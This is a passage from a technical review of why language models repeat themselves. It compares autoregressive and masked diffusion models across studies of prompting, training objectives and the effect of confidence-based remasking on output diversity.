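It is less clear that the probabilities in the prompt matter. Human raters scored pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

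| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the added diversity came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found Verbalized Sampling no better overall than asking for all the answers in one list. On questions with many correct answers and a limit of 100 replies, Llama 8B covered 92% of the correct answers with the plain list and 94% when the list included probabilities. GPT-4o covered 93% with the plain list and 87% with probabilities.

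Changing the sampler has worked less well. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p at temperature 2, and 61% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. They concluded that training should do more to increase diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that this result shows only that min-p does not add variety. In their own tests, prompting reliably added variety.

Springer and colleagues change the training. Their method separates what an answer is about from how the model words it, and lets fine-tuning alter only the wording:

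1. During pretraining, short labels such as "TOPIC: family relationships" or "ACTION: departure" precede each passage, so the model learns to predict a wide range of labels.
2. During fine-tuning, the example answers have labels too, but the loss skips them. The model learns how to answer given a label, and its habits in choosing labels stay much as they were.
3. When a user sends a prompt, the model first samples labels and then writes an answer to fit them.

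At 2.5 billion parameters, the entropy of story features was 8.56 for an ordinary base model, 6.88 after standard fine-tuning and 8.30 with the new method, which closes about 85% of the gap. Average accuracy on nine reasoning and knowledge tests was practically unchanged, at 62.3% against 62.4%. Both halves of the method are necessary. Entropy fell to 7.01 when the model wrote without sampled labels, and adding labels only during fine-tuning left diversity close to that of standard fine-tuning. Developers therefore have to plan for the method before pretraining. The experiments stop at supervised fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether the diversity would survive preference tuning.

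Other methods modify existing models. *CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) looks for weights that are important on prompts such as "Surprise me" but not on prompts such as "Be precise", and scales them up. In a study, 720 human raters judged the altered models' ideas for using everyday objects to be more original and surprising, but less useful. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to tie different kinds of answer to control tokens, so that a program can request variety by changing the token. *PRISM* (2026) also trains the model to produce several correct approaches on demand, which preserved diversity during later reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.

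### Which causes also apply to diffusion models

When a masked diffusion model commits one token per pass at a temperature below 1, the probability of its answer is a product of sharpened factors, so small preferences compound as they do in a left-to-right model. Sharpening each token also still differs from sharpening the whole answer, but the size of the difference now depends on the order in which the model fills in tokens. The tokens it commits first still limit later ones, though they need not be the opening words. A model that fills its answer in blocks of 32 tokens, however, must finish the first block before starting the next.

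Order and shape calibration are properties of a ranked list of candidate tokens. A diffusion model produces such a list for every masked position, so it could have the same faults. Banayeeanzade and colleagues studied only autoregressive models, which leaves open whether learning to fill gaps gives better-shaped distributions than learning to predict the next token.

The effects of tuning should carry over to diffusion models most fully. The typicality formula uses the probabilities of whole answers, regardless of the order in which a model writes them, so the same biased reward has the same optimum for both kinds of model. Supervised fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples also trains a diffusion model to imitate that narrow set. A heavily preference-tuned autoregressive assistant may therefore look more collapsed than a lightly tuned diffusion model for reasons unrelated to how either one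 generates text, so a fair comparison has to use the same training data and tuning for both.

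## Controlled comparisons of left-to-right and diffusion models

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 trained autoregressive and diffusion models on the same data. This removes a major confounder in comparing the diversity of their outputs, although the models in each study still differ in other ways.

### The opening words of a story

Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained one model of each kind on 50 million tokens from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models have 12 layers and the same width, and trained for 20,000 steps, or almost seven passes through the data.

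The diffusion model trained nearly as fast as the autoregressive model, at 48,343 tokens per second against 50,620, and finished in 113 minutes instead of 108. But it learned more slowly: its loss on held-out stories was still falling at the end, while the autoregressive model's loss was lowest at step 14,000 and then rose, a sign of overfitting. The two losses measure different things, so they don't show which model fits the stories better.

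Each model then wrote 1,000 texts of 128 tokens.

| Measure | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Texts with a unique five-word opening | 3.3% | 93.4% |
| Distinct-1 | 0.053 | 0.058 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.275 | 0.297 |
| Distinct-4 | 0.701 | 0.690 |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) | 0.341 | 0.334 |

The two models differ much more in the diversity of their openings than in the diversity of the text that follows. The autoregressive model begins 99.8% of its texts with the word "Once", but its Self-BLEU is not far above the diffusion model's, as it would be if it also generated the same few stories after that word.

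Vicentino attributes the difference in openings to architecture, arguing that an autoregressive model has to start with the most probable opening and cannot change it later, whereas a diffusion model can write the middle of a story before the beginning. But if a model has the exact probabilities and samples at temperature 1, filling order does not affect the distribution of its outputs. If 60% of the training texts begin with "Once", a perfect diffusion model will begin 60% of its texts that way, even if it fills in the first word last.

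A more likely explanation is that the two models started at different points in a story. Vicentino cut the training data into chunks, apparently without regard to where stories begin. A diffusion model that starts from a row of masks imitates a typical chunk, which starts in the middle of a story. One of the quoted diffusion samples begins "Mom asks. 'Yes, we can,' Anna and Ben say." Another begins with the end of a conversation about a hug and then continues "Once upon a time there were two best friends", so the diffusion model used the stock opening as soon as it reached the start of a new story.

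An autoregressive model needs some context to predict its first token. If the program supplies the marker that separates one story from the next, the model will start a new story, and "Once" is the obvious first word. The paper doesn't specify what context either model received.

The training data alone probably can't explain a figure of 99.8%. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) found the phrase "once upon a time" anywhere in the text of 59.4% of TinyStories stories, which matches the 59% that Banayeeanzade and colleagues give for stories that begin with the phrase. More stories will begin with "Once" and continue differently, but nobody seems to have published the total share that begin with "Once". If 60% of stories began with "Once", 30% with a second word and 10% with a third, the autoregressive model's sampler (temperature 0.8, top-p 0.9) would raise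 "Once" to about 70%. Something else must have contributed, perhaps a fixed prompt or a portion of the data with more standard openings.

The stock phrase comes from autoregressive models. *TinyStories* (2023) reports that prompts for children's stories gave very repetitive results even at a high temperature, so each prompt for the dataset included three random words from a list of about 1,500. This made the stories cover more subjects but evidently did much less to vary their first lines.

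The way a model's outputs begin can change drastically without any change to the model. *Moir* (2026) prompted an instruction-tuned OLMo 2 model, which is autoregressive, with only a start-of-text token. More than 52% of the outputs began with the same token, which marks the start of the assistant's turn in a chat. With one random token added at the start, the most common first token appeared in only 0.66% of outputs.

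The samplers in Vicentino's experiment also favoured the diffusion model. The autoregressive model used nucleus sampling, which reduces variety, while the diffusion model started at a temperature of 1.2 and cooled to 0.5 over 100 passes. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that continuations from several autoregressive models were less diverse than the training text even with unaltered probabilities, less diverse still with nucleus sampling, and least diverse with greedy decoding.

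The diffusion sampler also penalised repetition by dividing the network's score for every token already in the text by 1.3 before converting scores to probabilities. A token with a score of 10 drops to 7.7, which makes it ten times less likely relative to unused tokens. This favours new words and so raises Distinct-1. The penalty also applies to "the" and to full stops, so it may have caused some of the diffusion model's grammatical errors. Vicentino describes the diffusion text as less fluent based on examples, without measuring fluency. The sampler commits one token in each of 100 passes, which fills only 100 of the 128 positions, so it is unclear how it completes a text.

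The diffusion model has 162.7 million parameters, 32% more than the autoregressive model's 123.6 million. The autoregressive model probably uses a single vocabulary table for both input and output, while the diffusion model has two. Such a table has 768 numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens, or 38.6 million parameters, which is close to the 39.1 million difference. Sharing one table in the diffusion model would have made the models nearly equal in size, although Vicentino regards the difference as inherent in the design.

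A better test would give both models the same story-boundary marker and sample both at temperature 1. Until someone runs it, the near-equal scores for the whole texts are better evidence than the openings, and they suggest the two models differ little in wording. Each model was trained only once, so a gap of 0.007 in Self-BLEU could easily be chance.

### Twenty existing models

Shared wording is a weak measure of similarity in content. Zhang and colleagues measured content with embeddings. In their sample of ten existing left-to-right models and ten existing diffusion models, the diffusion models had higher semantic diversity on average, but the difference was tiny. The table gives averages, with the range across models in brackets. Semantic coherence is the average similarity between one sentence and the next.

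| Measure | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic diversity | 0.589 (0.569–0.604) | 0.597 (0.580–0.620) |
| Semantic coherence | 0.604 (0.557–0.634) | 0.649 (0.625–0.665) |
| Three-token entropy | 12.50 (12.03–12.73) | 11.46 (9.91–11.96) |
| Texts kept after filtering | 99% | 75% |

The clearest difference in the table is that diffusion models use a narrower set of phrases. Their entropy range doesn't overlap with that of left-to-right models, while the ranges for semantic diversity overlap heavily.

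The last row complicates both comparisons because Zhang and colleagues discarded extremely short or very repetitive texts before taking any measurements, and these came mostly from diffusion models. Dream has the highest semantic diversity of all 20 models, but its score is based on the 215 of 1,000 texts that were kept. Without Dream, the diffusion average falls to 0.595.

Discarding texts also affects entropy, which cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of n-grams in the corpus. If the texts are equally long, discarding a quarter of them lowers this maximum by 0.29. The observed entropy gap is 1.04, so the smaller corpora could explain some of it but probably not most.

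These models also differ in training data and tuning, and each ran with its own default sampler. The comparison fairly represents what a user gets from each model, but it can't show why their outputs differ.

### Eight training objectives

To find one, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 120 million parameters from scratch, each on 2 billion tokens of web text. They broke the difference between autoregressive and diffusion training into four parts:

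- Context: a diffusion model predicts a token from the text on both sides of it, an autoregressive model from the text on the left only.
- Masked input: a diffusion model's input contains masks, whereas an autoregressive model's input is clean text.
- Masked targets: the diffusion loss counts only the masked positions, and the autoregressive loss counts every position.
- Weighting: the diffusion loss has the factor $1/t$, where $t$ is the masking level.

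Only eight of the combinations make sense. Two-sided context requires masking, because a network that reads both sides of a clean text can copy the token it is meant to predict. The factor $1/t$ compensates for the number of masked targets, so it is useful only when the loss is restricted to them. The first of the eight combinations is the ordinary autoregressive objective, and the last is the diffusion objective.

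| Context | Masked input | Masked targets | Weighting | Semantic diversity and coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | No | No | No | Lower |
| Left | Yes | No | No | Lower |
| Left | No | Yes | No | Lower |
| Left | No | Yes | Yes | Lower |
| Left | Yes | Yes | No | Lower |
| Left | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lower |
| Both sides | Yes | Yes | No | Higher |
| Both sides | Yes | Yes | Yes | Higher |

All eight models generated text left to right, one token at a time, at temperature 1 without truncation. For the diffusion model, this is the same as using blocks of one token. Each model continued 512 prompts. Zhang and colleagues compared the models at points in training where they had the same next-token loss on web text.

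The two models trained with context on both sides scored higher on semantic diversity and coherence than the other six, while entropy was about the same for all eight. Rows five and seven of the table differ only in context, as do rows six and eight, and both pairs showed a large gap. The pattern held across three random seeds and four embedding models. It also appeared with a different, smaller architecture and with TinyStories as the training data.

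This difference must come from the probabilities the networks learned. All eight models wrote in the same order, and the diffusion model had no extra information while writing, because everything to the right of the next token was still masked. Two imperfect models can have the same average error and still assign wrong probabilities to different texts.

Diffusion models usually need more training to reach a given next-token loss, so in a comparison at equal loss, the autoregressive model may have been at an earlier stage of training. But several of the left-context models also trained on masked input or on only some of the targets, which should slow their training too, and they still grouped with the ordinary autoregressive model. The length of training is therefore a less likely explanation than the context.

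The more serious limitation is that the study does not measure mode collapse. Its formula gives corpus diversity, which splits into two parts:

$$\text{Div} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_c\left[1 - \lVert \mu_c \rVert^2\right]}_{\text{within prompts}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_c\,\lVert \mu_c - \mu \rVert^2}_{\text{between prompts}}$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average embedding of a model's answers to prompt $c$, and $\mu$ is the average over all prompts. The first part is within-prompt diversity, and the second is how far apart the answers to different prompts are. If a model has one fixed answer for each of 1,000 prompts and the embeddings of those answers are all at right angles, it can score as high as 0.999, all of it from the second part.

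Zhang and colleagues generated one text per prompt, so their data cannot separate variation within prompts from variation between them. Training with context on both sides may make a model's responses to the same prompt more varied, or it may keep each text closer to the subject of its prompt. The second explanation fits the observed combination at least as well as the first, because staying closer to the subject would raise both coherence and variation between prompts. The finding of equal entropy is specific to left-to-right generation, because entropy falls when a diffusion model commits its most confident tokens first.

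### A task with a hidden plan

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured repeated answers to a single request, using artificial tasks in which a program can check every answer. The main task is called sibling discovery.

The task uses a family tree with 5 parents, each of whom has 500 children. A valid answer names two siblings and then their parent. The model trains on a set of these triplets but never receives the tree, so it must infer which children belong to which parent and then produce valid triplets that were not in its training data. There are about 1.25 million valid triplets, counting the two orders of the siblings separately.

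Nagarajan and colleagues compare this to the riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but the writer must think of it first, because it determines which two things the question can bring together. Likewise, the parent comes last in the triplet but determines which children can appear together.

Their score, algorithmic creativity, is

$$\text{Score} = \frac{\text{different outputs that are valid and absent from the training data}}{\text{all outputs}}$$

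In their illustration, a model produces eight triplets. Three are invalid, two are copies of training examples, and one repeats another output. The remaining two count, so the score is 2/8, or 0.25. Unlike entropy or Self-BLEU, this score can't be raised by nonsensical output. Because it combines three kinds of failure, the researchers report copying separately.

The easiest way to produce a triplet is to pick a parent and then pick two of that parent's children. A model that works this way needs to learn only which parent each child has, which is 2,500 facts. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that next-token training steers a model away from this method:

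1. The model learns to predict the parent with both children already in its input. This is easy, because the parent is whoever the two children have in common.
2. Once the model has this shortcut, the parent's position in the text gives it no further reason to learn to choose a parent in advance.
3. The model must therefore learn the second child directly from the first. There are about 1.25 million such pairs, 500 times as many as the parent-child facts.

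Next-token training is short-sighted in this sense, but the argument is about how much data a model needs. The chain rule guarantees that an autoregressive model can still represent the right distribution, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect the disadvantage to shrink as the training set grows.

### Training without the earlier tokens

One way to block the shortcut is to hide the children while the model learns to predict the parent. Teacherless training does this by replacing the earlier tokens of the answer with dummy tokens $d$. For a prompt $c$ and an answer $x$, the two objectives maximise

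$$\text{next-token: } \sum_i \log p_\theta(x^i \mid c, x^{<i}) \qquad\qquad \text{teacherless: } \sum_i \log p_\theta(x^i \mid c, d^{<i})$$

Nagarajan and colleagues trained Gemma, an autoregressive model with 2 billion parameters, on a mixture of the two. It still generated answers left to right. Its score on sibling discovery was nearly five times as high as after next-token training alone, even though the researchers chose a learning rate that suited next-token training.

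Scores rose by a similar factor on triangle discovery, where the model must name three mutually connected points in a hidden network. They also rose on two tasks where the model must produce a scrambled list of links that form a ring or a chain when put in order. Copying was the main reason next-token training did badly in nearly every setting.

The researchers also compared SEDD, a diffusion model with 90 million parameters, with a version of GPT-2 that has 86 million. The diffusion model scored up to five times as high. Teacherless training gave GPT-2 little or no benefit, which agrees with earlier reports that small models find the objective hard to learn.

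If short-sightedness causes the problem, putting the parent first should help next-token training. It did, but the score was still far below that of teacherless training with the parent last. Teacherless training also improved with the parent first, giving the highest score. The hidden plan is therefore part of the explanation, but the training methods evidently differ in some other way too. Reordering could not help on the other three tasks, since every part of the answer depends equally on every other part.

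The evidence from ordinary language is weaker. Nagarajan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models to summarise news articles and generated five summaries of each. At equal summary quality, teacherless training made the larger models' summaries slightly more varied on one dataset. On a second dataset the effect did not always appear, and smaller models showed no gain. Summarising is a poor test of variety because it leaves few choices open, but it is not yet known whether the fivefold gains carry over to stories or ideas.

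*Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) supports the part of the argument about planning, since diffusion models in its controlled path-finding tasks used information from elsewhere in the path to avoid difficult early choices. Among full-sized models, the diffusion models did best on number puzzles and Sudoku, although DiffusionGemma did much worse than the others at planning trips. These experiments measured whether answers were correct, and a model that is good at finding a correct path may not find many different ones.

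### Random seeds in the input

An autoregressive model normally gets its variety from randomly sampling each token. Nagarajan and colleagues also tested putting randomness into the input, which they call seed-conditioning. Each training example begins with its own string of random characters, unrelated to its content. The model then receives a new random string each time it generates an answer.

With a new seed each time, the models gave varied and valid answers even under greedy decoding. Longer seeds gave higher scores, and Gemma benefited most. With temperature sampling and no seeds, Gemma scored close to zero because it had collapsed onto a few answers.

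It is not well understood why meaningless strings work. One suggestion from the researchers is that a seed lets the model settle on one idea at the start instead of averaging over many possible ideas at each token. In the earlier random-digit problem, for example, a model with seeds doesn't have to make all ten digits equally likely. It can put nearly all the probability on one digit each time, as long as different seeds lead to different digits. Greedy decoding then never draws from the tail of invalid tokens.

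With new seeds, a model with teacherless training copied its training examples much less than a next-token model did. In a separate check with the training seeds, it reproduced those examples perfectly, so teacherless training does not reduce copying merely by limiting what a model can store.

An independent reproduction by Vansh Bansal found a flaw in part of the evidence for seeds. The GPT-2 software used top-k sampling with $k = 50$ by default. If each child is one token, a model without a seed can start with only 50 of the 2,500 children and follow each with only 50 others. At most 2,500 of the 1.25 million valid triplets, or 0.2%, can then appear. Each new seed can change which 50 tokens are available, so seeds partly undo this restriction.

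Nagarajan and colleagues report that, for GPT-2 on the two discovery tasks, seeds beat temperature sampling only when top-k is on. The default top-k of 50 may have lowered GPT-2's scores in the comparison with diffusion on those tasks. It does not affect the ring and chain tasks, which use fewer than 50 different tokens, or the Gemma experiments, which did not use top-k.

Seed-conditioning needs special training and gave diffusion models no benefit. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) includes a version that doesn't need the training. It prompts an ordinary assistant to write out a random string, or copy one supplied by the program, and to base any arbitrary choices in its answer on that string. Like Verbalized Sampling, this version relies on a tuned model's ability to follow instructions. The original result was surprising because the model wasn't told what the string was for, whereas here the prompt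 explains its purpose.

Other follow-up work reuses the tasks without repeating the comparison. The models in *Multiple Token Divergence* (2025) have an extra module that predicts several tokens ahead. The sampling method shifts the main model's probabilities towards or away from the module's simpler predictions. Tuning the shift and temperature together gave clearly higher scores on all four tasks than tuning the temperature alone. Shifting towards the simpler predictions helped on the discovery tasks, and shifting away from them helped on the ring and chain tasks. A trained model can therefore still produce some of the variety that temperature sampling misses.

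Raghunathan restates the claims about short-sightedness and seeds in *The Creative Limits of Next-token Prediction*, an invited talk at ICLR 2026. The talk is not independent confirmation, because Raghunathan was one of the original researchers. Bansal's reproduction remains the closest thing to a replication, and it covers only the GPT-2 experiments.

### Training or writing order

The three studies provide stronger evidence that training affects diversity than that writing order does. When writing left to right, the web-text models with two-sided context had higher semantic diversity, and Gemma scored higher after teacherless training. An autoregressive model can therefore gain some of the variety associated with diffusion if it is trained to predict tokens without the usual access to the words just before them.

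None of the experiments isolates the effect of generation order. Vicentino changed the order along with the sampler and probably the starting point, and SEDD differs from GPT-2 in its training as well as its order. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to sample one trained diffusion model many times on the same prompts at temperature 1 and vary only the rule for choosing the next position. In the closest existing test, by Che and colleagues, switching between random and confidence-based orders made little difference to the gender of a story's main character.

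These studies also provide little evidence about why finished assistants repeat themselves, because the models they compare are small and had no preference tuning. None of them shows whether a diffusion model would keep more of its variety than a left-to-right model under the same tuning.

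## How committing the surest words first reduces diversity in diffusion models

Most programs that run masked diffusion models commit the tokens the model is most confident in at each pass. Two different rules do this. Top-probability position selection preserves the variety that a higher temperature adds, while low-confidence remasking, LLaDA's usual rule, discards most of it.

### Two rules under one name

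The rules are easiest to compare when the program commits one token per pass:

| Step | Low-confidence remasking | Top-probability position selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draw a token at every masked position | At every masked position, find the probability of the most likely token |
| 2 | Look up the model's probability for each drawn token | Go to the position where that probability is highest |
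| 3 | Commit the draw with the highest probability and mask the others again | Draw a token there and commit it, whatever it is |

In symbols, let $p_i(v)$ be the model's probability for token $v$ at masked position $i$, and let $p_i^{(T)}$ be the same distribution at temperature $T$. Low-confidence remasking draws $\tilde{x}_i \sim p_i^{(T)}$ at every masked position, and top-probability selection draws only after it has chosen a position. They choose the position $i^*$ by

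$$\text{low-confidence: } i^* = \arg\max_i \, p_i(\tilde{x}_i) \qquad\qquad \text{top-probability: } i^* = \arg\max_i \max_v \, p_i(v)$$

At temperature 0, the model always draws the most likely token at each position, so the two formulas agree and the rules produce the same text. Above 0, they can differ a lot. Suppose the first of two masked positions is "the" (probability 0.9) or "a" (0.1), and the second is independently "dog" (0.6) or "cat" (0.4). With top-probability selection, the program fills the first position, writing "a" 10% of the time.

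With low-confidence remasking, the program draws a word at both positions and commits the more probable one. Both nouns are more probable than "a", so if the program draws "a", it commits the noun, masks the first position again and draws again there in the next pass. The text therefore contains "a" only if the program draws it twice in a row, which happens 1% of the time.

| Sampling at temperature 1 | the dog | the cat | a dog | a cat |
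|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-probability selection | 54% | 36% | 6% | 4% |
| Low-confidence remasking | 59.4% | 39.6% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

The output here no longer follows the model's distribution, even though the probabilities are exact and the temperature is 1. Filling order makes no difference only if the program picks each position without regard to the token it drew there, and low-confidence remasking breaks that condition.

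Jeon, Jeon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* that researchers call both top-probability selection and low-confidence remasking "confidence-based decoding". They found four papers that describe top-probability selection but whose released code runs low-confidence remasking at temperatures above 0. The released code may not have produced every result in those papers, but a reader can't tell from the description alone which rule a diversity result applies to.

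The word "remasking" is used for two different operations. Low-confidence remasking masks only tokens that the program has just drawn and not yet committed, while other methods, such as WINO, mask committed tokens that now look doubtful. Frković, Jazbec and Zhang (2026) found in *Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models* that WINO reduces diversity further when the program samples at random.

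### How competition removes improbable tokens

Jeon and colleagues calculate the size of the effect in a simple case where every position has the same distribution, independent of the others. Let $c$ be the probability of the most likely token after the temperature adjustment, and let $m$ be the number of masked positions left. With top-probability selection, the program commits some other token with probability $1-c$. With low-confidence remasking, a single draw of the top token anywhere beats every other draw. Another token survives only if the program fails to draw the top token at all $m$ positions:

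$$P_{\text{top-probability}}(\text{other token}) = 1-c \qquad\qquad P_{\text{low-confidence}}(\text{other token}) = (1-c)^m$$

As a text of $L$ tokens fills up, $m$ falls from $L$ to 1. Adding up the passes gives the expected number of other tokens in the finished text under low-confidence remasking:

$$\sum_{m=1}^{L} (1-c)^m = \frac{1-c}{c}\left[1-(1-c)^L\right] \le \frac{1-c}{c}$$

The limit on the right does not depend on length, so in a long text these tokens become a vanishing share of the total.

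Their worked example has 128 positions and 20 possible tokens. The most likely token has probability 0.1, and the other 19 share the remaining 0.9 equally. At temperature 1, the first token the program commits is one of these 19 less likely tokens with probability $0.9^{128}$, or about 1 in 720,000. The finished text contains about 9 less likely tokens on average, whereas sampling every position directly from the model's probabilities would give about 115. Most of the 9 are committed near the end, when few masked positions remain that could draw the most likely token instead. The chance that a pass commits a less likely token is about 10% with 22 masks left, 48% with 7 and 90% with the last.

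| Temperature | Other tokens, top-probability selection | Other tokens, low-confidence remasking | Temperature at which top-probability selection gives the same share as low-confidence remasking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81% | 3.3% | 0.12 |
| 1 | 90% | 7.0% | 0.14 |
| 2 | 93% | 10.2% | 0.15 |
| Infinite | 95% | 14.8% | 0.16 |

Even an infinite temperature, at which the program draws all 20 tokens equally often, has about the same effect as a temperature of 0.16 under the other rule. Temperature changes only how often each token is drawn. The program still ranks the drawn tokens by the model's original probabilities, so it chooses the top token whenever that token is drawn.

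Shorter texts lose less diversity. At temperature 1, the share of other tokens is 27% with 32 positions but 1.8% with 512. Generating text in blocks of 32 positions should therefore reduce the effect, because only positions in the same block compete to be committed first.

The same reasoning applies to whole answers. In a second example, the model has ten possible answers of 128 tokens, and any two of them differ at every position. One has probability 0.2, and nine less likely answers share the other 0.8. The first committed token settles which answer the program will write. Low-confidence remasking produces one of those nine only if all 128 draws come from them, which has probability $0.8^{128}$, or about 4 in 10 trillion. Top-probability selection produces one of them 80% of the time.

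Both examples assume that every position is equally uncertain, and the position with "dog" and "cat" kept its 60–40 split under both rules. In real text, some tokens are nearly certain while others have many plausible options, and each committed token changes the probabilities of the rest. The formula therefore cannot predict how much diversity a real model loses.

### What LLaDA draws and what it commits

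To measure the loss, Jeon and colleagues generated 64 answers per prompt with LLaDA on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks. They counted how often the program committed a token other than the model's most likely one at that position. These are the results on GSM8K at a temperature of 1.2:

| Answer length and block size | Low-confidence remasking | Top-probability selection |
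|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens, one block | 0.7% | 37.6% |
| 256 tokens, blocks of 32 | 1.1% | 36.2% |

That is about one token versus 48 in a 128-token answer. As in the calculation, low-confidence remasking commits less likely tokens mainly when only two or three masks remain in a block.

The tokens drawn in each pass are varied. Many have a probability of 0.6 to 0.7, and raising the temperature lowers these probabilities further. The program discards this variety by committing the surest tokens, which typically have a probability above 0.9 at every temperature tested.

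Low-confidence remasking rejects bad tokens as well as unusual good ones, which helps explain why it does well when a user wants only one answer. A higher share of lower-ranked tokens isn't automatically better, because a text in which more than a third of the tokens are second choices or worse may well contain many errors.

Repeated answers under low-confidence remasking still differ. On GSM8K, two answers to the same prompt had different tokens at 51% of positions at temperature 0.6 and 71% at 1.2. This measure overstates the difference, because one inserted word shifts everything after it. The order in which the model filled the positions also varied more at higher temperatures, and answers whose orders differed more also differed more in text (correlations of 0.79 to 0.94).

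Jeon and colleagues infer that the order in which positions are filled is a major source of the remaining variety. A random draw decides which position is filled first, so different runs continue from different contexts, nearly always with the model's top choice. The correlation alone doesn't prove this, since two different texts would probably have different filling orders anyway. But the model almost never commits a less likely token, which leaves few other sources of variety.

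### Why entropy falls, and a simple fix

Zhang and colleagues proved a more general result than the calculation above, one that allows each position to have its own distribution. If the positions are independent and the model has learned their distributions exactly, text generated with low-confidence remasking never has higher entropy than the training distribution.

The proof looks at a pass in which the program commits only position $i$. Token $v$ gets through if the program draws it there and every rival draw is no more probable. Its chance of being the committed token is therefore proportional to

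$$p_i(v) \times \prod_{j \neq i} P\big(\text{the draw at } j \text{ has probability at most } p_i(v)\big)$$

where $j$ runs over the other masked positions. The product acts as a weight that never favours a less probable token over a more probable one. In the first pass of the "the dog" example, it is 1 for "the" and 0 for "a". After weighting, the top token has at least as large a share as before, and so do the top two together, the top three, and so on. A distribution that changes in this way cannot gain entropy. The full proof applies the argument position by position.

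The theorem also covers a faster variant, dynamic low-confidence remasking, which commits every draw whose probability exceeds a threshold, or the most probable draw if none does. *Sampler Drift and Learning Error in Self-Distilled Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Han, 2026) extends the result to programs that commit a fixed number of tokens per pass.

The effect does not depend on the strong assumption of independence. Han calculated an exact case with 12 positions, where the text ends at each position with probability 5% and nothing follows the end. The most likely outcome is that the text never ends, with probability $0.95^{12}$, or 54%. Low-confidence remasking with two tokens per pass, in blocks of six, raises this probability to 75%. Committing two tokens per pass at random positions cannot raise it above 54%, so the increase comes from ranking the sampled tokens by confidence.

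For real text, Zhang and colleagues used the small diffusion models from their comparison of training objectives and committed one token per pass in blocks of 2, 8 and 32. Both versions of low-confidence remasking consistently lowered n-gram entropy compared with writing left to right. Choosing positions at random, or those whose token distributions had the lowest entropy, had little effect on n-gram entropy.

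N-gram entropy is only a stand-in for the entropy of whole texts, which is hard to compute because a diffusion model can write the same text in many orders. The researchers got round this by scoring the texts with the model's left-to-right probabilities. Let $p_{\text{conf}}$ be the distribution of texts from low-confidence remasking and $p_{\text{seq}}$ the distribution from left-to-right writing. Then

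$$H(p_{\text{conf}}) \le -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{conf}}} \log p_{\text{seq}}(x) < H(p_{\text{seq}})$$

The first inequality always holds, but the second is an empirical result, and the measured gap was large. Low-confidence remasking therefore also lowers the entropy of the full text. It is probably a main reason why existing diffusion models use a narrower set of phrases than autoregressive ones.

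To fix this, the program chooses a position, discards the token it drew there, and draws again from the same distribution. The network has already computed the probabilities, so the second draw needs no further network evaluation. The new token doesn't influence the choice of position, so the condition for order-independence holds again. In the experiments, the extra draw restored n-gram entropy to about the left-to-right level.

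The effect on semantic diversity is less consistent. Low-confidence remasking raised it on web text but lowered it on TinyStories, and the second draw removed both effects. These effects were on corpus diversity, not within-prompt diversity.

### A ceiling on entropy

Fang and colleagues derive a limit from confidence alone. They call a sampler confidence-gated if it commits a token only at positions where the most likely token has probability at least $1-\delta$. The highest entropy that such a position can have comes from putting exactly $1-\delta$ on one token and spreading $\delta$ evenly over the rest of the vocabulary $V$. For a text $X$ of $L$ tokens, this gives

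$$H(X) \le L \cdot h(\delta), \qquad h(\delta) = -\delta \ln \delta - (1-\delta)\ln(1-\delta) + \delta \ln(|V|-1)$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 and $\delta = 0.05$, $h$ is $0.20 + 0.54 = 0.74$. The effective branching factor, $e^{H(X)/L}$, is then below 2.1. This factor is the number of equally likely options per token that would give the same entropy.

The same reasoning puts a lower bound on the probability the model assigns to its own text. Fang and colleagues therefore attribute both better single answers and poorer exploration to committing the surest words first, and propose a Metropolis–Hastings sampler to improve the trade-off.

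With a branching factor of 2.1, the ceiling over 256 tokens is equivalent to about $10^{82}$ equally likely answers. A sampler could stay below this ceiling and still cover every sensible solution to a problem, so the ceiling alone cannot explain why repeated sampling finds so few.

The ceiling also applies only when every committed token comes from a position that passes the gate, and many samplers have no such gate. Ordinary low-confidence remasking commits a fixed number of tokens per pass, even if the best draw has a probability of only 0.3. The threshold version commits its most probable draw when nothing reaches the threshold, because otherwise it would never finish.

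A few less certain positions raise the limit on the branching factor considerably. If the top token has probability 0.95 at 90% of positions and 0.5 at the other 10%, the limit rises from 2.1 to 3.6.

Low-confidence remasking doesn't fit the proof for two further reasons. The proof assumes that the program draws each committed token from that position's own distribution without comparing it with other draws, as top-probability selection does. It also assumes that the tokens committed so far determine which position comes next. Under low-confidence remasking, random draws decide the next position, and the resulting changes of order may supply much of the variety that remains. The ceiling is a sound result for gated samplers that choose a position first, but LLaDA doesn't usually run that way.

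### The flexibility trap

Ni and colleagues found that diffusion models solve fewer problems when they can write in any order than when they write only left to right, which they called the flexibility trap. They ran the same models in two ways, with low-confidence remasking in blocks of 32 tokens and strictly left to right. Both used 256 passes for 256 tokens at temperature 0.6. They also tried filling positions in random order. The table shows how LLaDA's pass rate, in percent, rises from one attempt to 128. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems and MBPP is a set of short programming tasks.

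| Benchmark | Low-confidence remasking | Left to right | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.6 → 97.0 | 78.0 → 99.0 | 43.3 → 97.5 |
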